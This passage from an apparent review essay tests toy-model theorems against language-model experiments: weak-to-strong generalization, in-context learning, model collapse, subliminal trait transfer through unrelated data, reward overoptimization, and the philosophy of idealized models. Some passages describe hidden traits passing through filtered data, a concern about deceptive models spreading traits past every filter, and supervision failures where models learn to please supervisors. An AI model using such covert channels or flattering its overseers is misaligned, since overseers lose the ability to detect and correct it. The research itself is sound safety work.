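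A student that starts with relevant knowledge is closer to a pre-trained language model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies such a student. The reward depends on one direction for each task, and pre-training has narrowed each direction down to a subspace of s dimensions out of d. The student then needs on the order of s^(3/2) examples labeled by the teacher, or about 1,000 when d = 10,000 and s = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a target whose first informative term is of degree 4, the corresponding bound for training the teacher is about 10 billion examples.

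The theorem shows that weak labels can efficiently bring out abilities that a model already partly has. It doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its teacher, because it guarantees only that the student's error falls to a level set partly by the teacher's errors. Awano and Suzuki also prove that, under certain conditions, the student keeps its abilities on other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the correct reward can destroy them. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

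### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Another group of theories needs no account of training. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them.

All three quantities are average squared differences. The student must be the closest match to the teacher among all the functions it can represent. These functions must include the correct one and form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also in the set. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem, since the lines from the student to the teacher and to the correct function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the teacher's error is 0.1 and the disagreement is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

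*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends this result to the losses used in classification. It also replaces the convexity assumption with a weaker one that adds an error term.

A developer can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers, which makes the theory attractive for supervising superhuman systems. But disagreement indicates improvement only if the theory's conditions hold. In the two-speed example, a student that has not started training outputs zero and disagrees with the teacher by 0.9, so the formula would put its error at no more than −0.8, an impossible negative value. This also happened in practice when Charikar's team used the formula to choose among teachers for predicting properties of molecules. For the best-ranked teacher in one table, the formula gave an upper bound of −0.89 on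 the student's error, which was actually 1.39. The ranking was still useful because teachers with lower bounds tended to produce better students.

If the gain does come from disagreement, it may shrink as models become more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, and that instruction tuning makes this worse.

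### Systematic errors

Human supervisors probably make some systematic mistakes. They may consistently prefer confident or flattering answers, for example, and a capable model could learn such a preference quickly. The random-feature theorems assume that the student learns the teacher's errors slowly. In the two-speed example, if the student learned the spurious patterns as fast as the target, its error would not fall below the teacher's 0.1, no matter when training stopped.

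Burns and colleagues found the same dependence in language models. Students' results varied widely across sets of labels with the same overall accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. Students largely ignored random mistakes but quickly learned simple ones, such as wrong labels on the longest prompts. In the most extreme test, each prompt stated the teacher's answer, which made copying it trivial, and the average PGR fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Adding the confidence term had raised PGR to around 80 percent on the original tasks, but in this test it raised the average to only about 5 percent.

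This is a mild version of the reporter in Christiano and colleagues' diamond example, which learns to say what humans would believe. A superhuman model trained on human text would probably be very good at predicting its supervisors' judgments. The students in the main experiments had no similar training in predicting small models, so the results may be too optimistic.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, prove a theorem about one kind of systematic error. A teacher that has seen cows mostly in pastures and camels mostly in deserts may rely on the background to tell them apart. Let a be the share of unusual examples, such as cows in deserts, in the teacher's training data, and b their share in the data the teacher labels for the student. In a linear regression model, the student always beats the teacher if a = b and the student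 has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink as (a − b)² grows. A balanced dataset can therefore be worse for the student than one with the same imbalance as the teacher's.

Experiments with pre-trained image models supported the theorem. Liu and colleagues also improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. But in the theorem, both models can represent the correct answer exactly, and the teacher errs only because its data are limited. The theorem therefore doesn't cover human biases that persist however many examples people see.

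### Comparisons with language models

The theoretical papers mostly rely on simulations and image data, so the best evidence about language models still comes from the 2023 experiments. Those experiments support the basic mechanism behind early stopping. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 in reward modeling.

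However, Burns and colleagues had to use correct labels to find that moment, and the supervisors of a superhuman system wouldn't have those labels. On language tasks, a stopping rule based on the teacher's labels captured only about a third of the benefit. The toy models don't solve this problem, because their best stopping time depends on the unknown target.

Early stopping also explains only part of the gain. When teacher and student were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors even without early stopping. Other forms of regularization, such as stronger weight decay and dropout, did not significantly improve results. Training the head before the other layers, the remedy suggested by Kumar and colleagues' theorem on distorted features, did not either.

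Prior knowledge probably accounts for much of the rest. The largest models could do many of the tasks with five examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning on weak labels also made the right answers easier to read from a model's internal activity. A linear classifier trained on that activity with correct labels scored 72 percent before the fine-tuning and 78 percent after. Awano and Suzuki's theorem gives a possible reason, but a random-feature student has no prior knowledge to bring out.

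Nobody appears to have tested the squared rate on language models, and the published accuracies can't show whether it holds. In the AlexNet experiment, the teacher's error rate was 43.4 percent, and squaring it gives 19 percent. The student had an error rate of 25 percent even when trained on correct labels, so it could not have reached that level. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the target perfectly, and it concerns squared error, not the share of wrong answers. A fair test would need a task with numerical answers, several teachers of different quality, and a student whose error when trained on correct labels is much lower than the square of each teacher's error.

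| Result | Grade for language models |
|---|---|
| A student that stops early can beat its teacher | Explained afterwards |
| The student's error is at best about the square of the teacher's | Untested |
| The gain is small when the teacher can't represent part of the target | Untested |
| The student's error falls faster with data than a badly tuned teacher's, but not faster than a well-tuned one's | Untested |
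| Random-feature theorems as an account of eliciting prior knowledge | Missed |
| Weak labels bring out features that a pre-trained student partly knows | Explained afterwards |
| A student learns hard signals from examples that also contain easy ones | Untested |
| The gain is at least as large as the disagreement | Explained afterwards |
| The gain shrinks when the shares of unusual examples differ | Untested |

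The theories match the language-model results only qualitatively. The grade for disagreement reflects two earlier findings on the language tasks. Larger students agreed less with their teachers and recovered more of the gap, and the confidence term had the same two effects. The theorem on unusual examples gets the grade "predicted" for pre-trained image models. None of the theories explains why reward modeling went so much worse than the other language tasks, or why larger students recovered less of the gap in chess.

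## In-context learning, training on generated data and hidden trait transfer

Theorists have also used solvable models to study how language models learn from examples in a prompt, from text that earlier models wrote, and from data that carry a trait no reader would notice. In each case, how well the theorem held for language models depended on a single assumption.

### Examples in the prompt

If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, a language model will usually supply the translation. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so it isn't obvious how it learns. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) offers one possible mechanism by showing that an attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent.

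Their task is linear regression. The prompt contains N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), each packed into one token, followed by a new input x. Suppose a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η. Its prediction for x is then

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention layer computes a similar sum. It compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each of the other tokens, and adds up those tokens' value vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. If the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the layer scales its output by η/N, the two sums are identical. This requires linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normally makes the weights positive and sum to 1.

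Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the new input is 3. With η = 0.3, the layer predicts 0.15 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 4.5, while the right answer is 6. The layer also subtracts its prediction for each example from yᵢ, leaving 0.5 and 1. A second layer can then repeat the step on these remainders, which raises the prediction to 5.625.

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten examples each. Its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, even on inputs of a different size from those in training. The researchers hypothesized that in-context learning in language models relies on similar mechanisms, but expected linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex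 process".

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that these toy transformers were trained only on regression prompts, in the same format as the test. Language models train on ordinary text and develop in-context learning without being explicitly trained for it. Shen and colleagues therefore gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples from each of four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the results.

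In-context learning and gradient descent differed most clearly in how the order of examples affected them. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order can't matter. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed LLaMA's answers considerably, and by more than reordering them did under fine-tuning with two optimizers that can be sensitive to order. The model's ten most likely next tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples. It needed 512 examples to reach 69 percent and match what prompting achieved with a few.

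These comparisons don't rule out every form of gradient descent. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, for 200 passes through the examples. The construction instead takes a few steps on a small linear model represented inside the network, and they could not search for every such model. They also argued that the constructed key and query matrices are almost entirely zeros, unlike LLaMA's. This argument is weaker, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices must match, and denser matrices can have the same products. The evidence about order has neither problem, because the construction sums over the examples and so can't reproduce any effect of their order.

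Researchers also disagree about transformers trained only on regression. Shen and colleagues report that Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small models, while larger models behaved more like an exact least-squares solution. More recently, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context using a kernel version of gradient descent.

The linear-attention theorem is graded "missed" for language models because it assumes that a prompt is an unordered set of examples. Shen and colleagues attribute a bolder claim to Dai and colleagues, that in-context learning in pretrained models is equivalent to fine-tuning. If this means exact equivalence with gradient descent, the claim is graded "contradicted", because the effect of example order is enough to refute it.

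### Text written by earlier models

As generated text spreads online, more of it ends up in the training data of later models. Model collapse is the decay that can result when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 with several kinds of model, including language models, training each generation on a fixed amount of data from its predecessor. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe then solved a linear-regression version in which new data also replace the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues used the same regression but let the data accumulate.

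The first model fits T real examples with d features and noise of variance σ². It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and these become training data for the second model, and so on. When the data are replaced, each model copies the previous model's coefficients and adds an error of its own. These errors are independent, so their variances add up. After n generations the test error is

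σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n.

When the data accumulate, generation n trains on n batches of T examples. The older batches alone would reproduce the previous model, and the new batch is only 1/n of the total, so the new noise shifts the coefficients by only 1/n as much. Its contribution to the squared error shrinks by 1/n², and the test error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Dohmatob and colleagues pointed out a case in between, in which generated data replace the old data but each new dataset is larger than the last, to match the size of the accumulated one. The terms then shrink as 1/n, and the error grows without limit, but only logarithmically. As multiples of the first model's error, the three results are approximately:

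| Generations | Data replaced | Replaced by growing datasets | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

After ten generations, replacing the data has therefore produced more than six times as much error as accumulating them. Even with accumulation, the tenth model's error is 55 percent higher than the first's. If every batch had been real, ten times the data would have cut the error to about a tenth of its original value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar result from Kazdan and colleagues, in which models trained on accumulated data ended up worse than a model trained only on real data.

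Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both arrangements on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The first generation trained on TinyStories, and each model then generated a dataset of the same size for the next. With replacement, the test loss rose in every configuration, and by the eighth generation the largest model was producing nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so they ran a control with equally large datasets that contained only generated text. The loss still rose, but more slowly, as it does in the regression.

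Results from other kinds of model fit the theorem less closely. In a model that generates molecular structures, most of the damage from replacement came in the first generation trained on synthetic data. In an image generator trained on faces, the error kept rising even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than with replacement. Details such as glasses also disappeared from the generated faces. The language experiments are limited because even their "real" data, the original TinyStories, were machine-written.

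Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on the definition. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit. They list three other meanings in use: outputs that shrink to one or a few types, outputs that become uniform, and artifacts that grow from one generation to the next. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse as a gradual loss of performance. By that standard, the regression trained on accumulated data collapses, because its error rises in every generation. Under Gerstgrasser and colleagues' stricter definition, even an error that grows logarithmically counts as collapse, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times its starting value. When data is replaced instead, the error reaches that level in ten generations.

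Both regression results are "explained afterwards" for small language models. Earlier experiments had already shown the damage from replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues offer their proof as an explanation of what they had measured under accumulation. Which result applies depends on whether developers discard their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider accumulation more realistic because training sets have grown with each generation of models, more than tenfold from Llama 1 to Llama 3. But neither theorem includes new human writing or filtering of generated text, and both are untested for frontier systems.

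### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Generated data can also change a model without making it worse. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model told to love owls could pass on this preference through lists of numbers. They removed any references to owls from the lists, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on what remained. The copy began to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this from model collapse because it happens in a single round of training, the trait comes from outside the generated data, and it can be harmless or harmful. Alignment researchers worry that a deceptive or malicious model could pass on its traits through data that look safe to every reader and pass every filter.

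Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about one small step of training. A teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires a trait by taking a small gradient step. The student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs on inputs that may have nothing to do with the trait. To first order, this step can't move the student away from the teacher.

For squared error, the proof takes two lines. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on those inputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs have changed by JΔ, so gradient descent moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

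Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on those inputs unchanged. The teacher's step also pointed downhill on the loss that defines the trait, so the student's step lowers that loss too, or leaves it where it was. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same geometry to models that process images.

Suppose a model has two weights, p and q. Its preference for owls is p + q, and its choice of numbers depends on p − 2q. The teacher raises both weights by 0.1, so its preference for owls rises by 0.2 and p − 2q falls by 0.1. A student that learns only to lower p − 2q by 0.1 will change p by −0.02 and q by 0.04. Its preference for owls rises by 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's change. But if the student were a different model, whose choice of numbers depended on p + 2q, lowering that quantity by 0.1 would change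 p by −0.02 and q by −0.04, and its preference for owls would fall by 0.06.

### From one step to many

The theorem is another linear approximation around the starting weights, but real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the gradient alignment lasts. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that played no part in the task. A student with the same initial weights then learned to match the first network on only those three outputs, using images of random noise. Without training on any digits, the student classified 55 percent of them correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

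The student's steps pointed partly toward better digit classification 78 percent of the time. The average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions, but this slight alignment caused the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student learned the extra outputs just as well. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same effect from a kernel and shows that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass through them.

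The guarantee is also compatible with no transfer at all. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to imitate only its outputs for handwritten digits. Two small convolutional networks picked up essentially none of the confusion. In a setup like Kitkana and Arora's, Zhang and Chen also found that a student's accuracy rose and then fell as its teacher moved further from their shared starting point. The linear approximation becomes less accurate as that distance grows.

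### When language models pass on traits

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, and several later explanations treated this as a basic feature of subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts mostly like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student model learns a similar vector. Traits that they could not induce by adding a vector directly did not transfer. They suggest that transfer fails across models because different models represent the same concept differently.

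Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, which suggests that the trait passes through accidental connections shared by teacher and student. They concluded that transfer requires a shared starting point.

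Other researchers suspected that the effect was a quirk of the training method. Most experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of that addition. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent without them.

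The dependence on rank came from the training settings. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and used more data, and the trait transferred at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Low ranks needed only 10,000 examples, while full fine-tuning needed hundreds of thousands. This removes an apparent conflict with the theorem, whose proof doesn't involve rank.

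The need for a shared starting point also failed a direct test. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia and OLMo models on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, whose numbers came from an unbiased model:

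| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these counts were far above chance. The theorem covers only the first row, because it requires identical weights at the start of fine-tuning, and transfer was much stronger there than in the other rows. In OLMo, once the pretraining text differed, 37 percent of students were above every control with or without shared initial weights.

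Some of the signal may be simpler than the theorem suggests. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only the frequencies of the teacher's choices. When teacher and student were the same model, these lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of its numbers, picked up preferences from different models about as readily as from the same model. But those probabilities covered animal names, so the training signal was somewhat related to the trait.

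Traits can also pass between models through ordinary text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can transfer across models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes how positive sentiment about Catholicism or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through text that looks normal. Such text could contain hints that are meaningful to any model, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

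For language models that start from the same weights, the theorem of Cloud and colleagues gets the grade "explained afterwards", because they offered it to explain transfer they had already observed. The match is qualitative, since the proof gives the direction of the student's first step but not how strong the trait will become. The deciding assumption is that teacher and student share a starting point, which guarantees that direction, but the theorem doesn't imply that traits can't transfer otherwise. The claim that they can't gets the grade "contradicted" for small language models. A developer who used a different base model to keep out a teacher's unwanted traits would be relying on this unproved converse of the theorem.

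## What makes a toy model a good one

The theorems about in-context learning, model collapse and subliminal learning each depended on an assumption that only experiments on language models could check. Philosophers of science have long studied when people can rely on idealized models, which contain assumptions their users know to be false. Treating the Earth as a single point works for calculating its orbit, but Einstein's idealized model of a static universe failed. Philosophers disagree about what a good model has to share with its target, the real system people use it to study.

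### Adding the complications back

In 1985 Ernan McMullin defended idealized models by arguing that scientists can correct them step by step. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) discusses one of his examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In Bohr's model, the electron orbits a motionless nucleus and obeys Newton's mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His version accounted for fine details of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's had missed, and it matched Bohr's results when the electron moved much more slowly than light. Physicists could therefore calculate the error Bohr had introduced by ignoring relativity.

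The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, has a similar history. It ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation adds a constant for each:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

Setting a and b to zero recovers the simple law. For nitrogen at room temperature, the two equations differ by less than 0.1 percent at ordinary pressure and by about 4 percent at a hundred times that pressure. Engineers can use this comparison to decide when the simple law is good enough. Under the lazy scaling, width similarly controls how closely the linearized network approximates the full network, but no setting turns a deep linear network into a transformer.

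Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that scientists can seldom just reverse a simplification. They take their examples from economics, where the omitted factors may be too many to list or may depend on one another. Adding one back can then change how the rest of the model works. The overtraining theorem has this problem, since accounting for finite training steps revealed the learning rate as another likely cause of the damage.

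Luo and Chua accept that nobody can restore every detail, but they don't think anyone needs to. Sommerfeld's improved model of the atom, for example, still had a proton with no internal structure. They think comparing a model with a somewhat more realistic one is enough to justify using the simpler model, but only under the conditions where the two agree.

### Details that make no difference

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that some models need no correction because the details they leave out are irrelevant. In their main example, particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. Real fluids look nothing like this, but when physicists average over many particles, the model reproduces how a fluid flows through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

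To rule out coincidence as the explanation for the resemblance, physicists use renormalization, which repeatedly replaces groups of neighboring parts with their average. Systems that differ in detail can become alike after enough rounds, and physicists then assign them to the same universality class. The calculation also identifies the features that matter, which for fluids are locality (particles affect only their neighbors), conservation of quantities such as momentum, and symmetry.

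This is nearly the opposite of McMullin's view that scientists justify a model by adding details. Batterman, as Knuuttila and Morgan quote him, calls adding details to a minimal model "self-defeating". Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that if belonging to the same universality class allowed the grid to explain the fluid, it would also allow the fluid to explain the grid, and scientists don't reason that way. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different systems flow alike, and that the renormalization calculation does this. Without that calculation, people could still use the grid to make predictions, but they would not know how far to trust the resemblance.

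For most toy-model theorems about AI, nobody has shown that the result survives the differences between the toy model and real systems. For example, deep linear networks and language models both learn in stages, but nobody has shown that the differences between them are irrelevant to the stages. The closest equivalent to such a result is the universality hypothesis of Hastie and colleagues, which doesn't cover training that changes a network's features.

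### Agreement among false models

The biologist Richard Levins suggested studying a problem with several models that share one core assumption and simplify everything else differently. If they all give the same result, the result probably comes from that shared assumption. Levins wrote in 1968 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen 2023). The philosopher Michael Weisberg developed this idea, known as robustness analysis. Its conclusion is that, other things being equal, the result follows whenever the core structure is present. Weisberg argues that such a conclusion has some support even before anyone tests it directly. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober object that this amounts to confirming a claim without observing anything.

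Physicists' work on black holes shows what robustness can achieve. The earliest models assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry was responsible. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. Luo and Chua note that the proofs define a singularity differently, as a place where paths through spacetime end. The proofs removed the suspicion about symmetry but still assumed general relativity.

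### How things could work and how they do

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) divides toy models into two kinds. Embedded models belong to a well-confirmed theory. For example, a model of the Sun and one planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, so astronomers know how to add the other planets and correct the orbit. Embedded models can show how the systems they represent actually work.

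Autonomous models have no such theory behind them. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two groups start scattered at random over a grid, and people move if fewer than about 30 percent of their neighbors belong to their own group. The grid soon divides into separate neighborhoods. Schelling showed that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but the model can't establish that it arose this way in Chicago. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that neither McMullin's approach nor the minimal-model approach can establish this either, because no established theory guides the corrections and nobody has shown that factors the model omits, such as income, are irrelevant.

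By this standard, the linearized network is nearly embedded, since theorists can estimate the error of the approximation. Nobody has a well-confirmed theory of the errors that reward models make, so the independent-noise model of reward is autonomous and shows only what could happen.

### Five tests

These accounts conflict in places, but they suggest five questions that a reader can ask about any toy-model theorem:

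- Can anyone measure its assumptions in the target, and has anyone done so? Cagnetta and colleagues measured the two exponents in their scaling formula on real text. Aouad and colleagues' formula contains the share of responses relevant to a prompt, which nobody has measured.
- Is the target in the same regime? Developers have usually pre-trained language models far from the double descent peak. Simon and colleagues want theorists to state such limits along with the theory. They expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted ones.
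- Does the conclusion survive a change of assumption? The forecast for model collapse changed when Gerstgrasser and colleagues let old data accumulate.
- Did the model predict something new? Varma and colleagues' prediction of ungrokking is a good example.
- Does it beat a simpler account? A plain logarithm sometimes fit Aouad and colleagues' data about as well as their square-root law.

The value of new predictions is in dispute. McMullin argued that a model will keep leading to successful improvements only if it fits the real structure of its target. In *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, Bakshi (2022) calls one version of this argument "a cheap way out". The argument is stronger when the prediction is surprising and the theorist could not have adjusted the model to produce it.

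Passing more of these tests may also make a model less useful for understanding. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a simulation of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, based on real demographic data. It is more realistic than Schelling's grid, but probably too complicated for anyone to grasp.

### A reassuring conclusion that reverses

The independent-noise model of reward overoptimization fails the test of changed assumptions. Let V be an answer's gold reward and X the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is V + X. Suppose that V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, that V has a standard deviation of 1 and X of 2, and that their correlation is ρ. The expected change in gold reward per unit of proxy reward is then the covariance of V with the proxy, divided by the variance of the proxy:

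(1 + 2ρ) / (5 + 4ρ).

This is the formula from Majka and El-Mhamdi's model of correlated normal errors, with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 2ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Gold reward per unit of proxy reward | Expected gold reward of the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.45 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.08 | −0.40 |
| −0.9 | −0.57 | −2.19 |

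If the reward model's errors are independent of the gold reward, optimizing the proxy always helps, though inefficiently. If the correlation ρ between the two is negative, the reward model tends to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones. Optimizing the proxy then achieves nothing at ρ = −0.5 and does harm from the start at ρ = −0.6.

The reversal also depends on how much the errors vary. The gold reward falls only if ρ is below −σ_V/σ_X, where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of the gold reward and the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi ruled out a reversal by assuming that the errors vary less than the gold reward.

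This leaves a conditional statement of the kind Weisberg describes. If the gold reward and the error are jointly normal and ρ is above −σ_V/σ_X, then more optimization raises the expected gold reward. A developer who knows the gold rewards of some answers can check this condition. With 225 answers and a correlation near −0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05, small enough to distinguish −0.4 from −0.6.

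This example also supports Orzack and Sober's objection. For each value of ρ, the expected gold reward is a fixed multiple of the expected proxy reward, so it can't rise and then fall as the developer draws more answers. A theorist who varied only ρ might call that result robust, yet Gao and colleagues measured a curve that rises and then falls. All these models assume joint normality, and changing ρ doesn't test that assumption. Researchers could test it by measuring reward tails, as Kwa and colleagues did, or by checking whether errors are larger for worse answers.

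### Measuring the features of real networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested whether the theory of high-dimensional regression could predict test error from the training data alone when the features came from real networks. They computed the neural tangent kernels of image networks with 18 to 101 layers at their current weights, which were either random or pre-trained on ImageNet. They then ran ridge regression with these kernels on five image datasets, varying the amount of data and the strength of the penalty.

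The exact formulas for this error contain the true covariance of the features and the true coefficients, which nobody knows for photographs. Wei and colleagues therefore used generalized cross-validation (GCV), an estimate that statisticians introduced in 1978:

predicted test error = training error / s², with s = (1/N) Σᵢ λ/(λ + eᵢ).

Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the ridge penalty, and the eᵢ are eigenvalues computed from the training inputs. The training error needs little correction when the penalty dominates and s is close to 1, but the correction is large when the model fits its training data almost exactly and s is close to 0. For example, a training error of 0.01 and s = 0.2 give a predicted test error of 0.25. Wei and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true error if the features satisfy a certain law from random matrix theory.

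They compared GCV with two simpler predictors. One uses only the eigenvalues, and the other uses the size of the fitted coefficients, as many generalization bounds do. The correlations with the actual test error were:

| Images and network | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Size of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR10, pre-trained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
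| CIFAR100, pre-trained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pre-trained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pre-trained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

More than 90 percent of GCV's predictions were within 0.09 of the actual error, in both absolute and relative terms. The eigenvalue method did worse, even though Wei and colleagues fitted two of its constants to the test errors. The coefficient method predicted the wrong trend, because the coefficients grew with the amount of data while the error fell.

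Wei and colleagues also found that pre-trained features were spread over more directions than random ones, which contradicts the plausible assumption that pre-training helps by reducing images to a few important features. Pre-training helped because the correct labels lined up better with the strong directions. They used measurements of this alignment and of the eigenvalues to predict that the error on CIFAR100 would fall with exponent 0.016 for random weights and 0.128 for pre-trained ones. The actual exponents were 0.014 and 0.124, which means that ten times the data reduces the error by about 3 percent with random weights and 25 percent with pre-trained ones.

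This is unusually good numerical evidence, but it has two gaps. Wei and colleagues could not check the random matrix law directly because the law involves the unknown covariance, so they tested whether its consequences for measurable quantities agreed with one another. The theory also describes regression on a network's features, not the training of the network itself. On CIFAR100, kernel regression misclassified 19.0 percent of test images, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same network misclassified 15.9 percent. On Food-101 the figures were 21.3 and 15.3 percent.

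### Measuring frontier systems

Wei and colleagues needed the networks' weights, gradients and training data. Outsiders usually have none of these for a frontier system and can only send it prompts and read the answers. One could therefore object that these tests are useless for the systems alignment researchers worry about most.

One obstacle to testing toy-model theorems on frontier systems is access. Simon and colleagues point out that "every weight, activation, gradient, and loss value can be recorded" in deep learning, and the companies that train frontier systems can record these values for their own models. A company that uses a toy-model theorem to argue that its system is safe could publish the relevant measurements or let outside researchers make them. If it does neither, outsiders have good reason to treat the theorem as untested.

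Even companies could not repeat the kernel study at full scale. A table of similarities among 50,000 images has 2.5 billion entries, while one for a trillion tokens would have 10²⁴. Companies would have to use samples and check whether those samples were representative.

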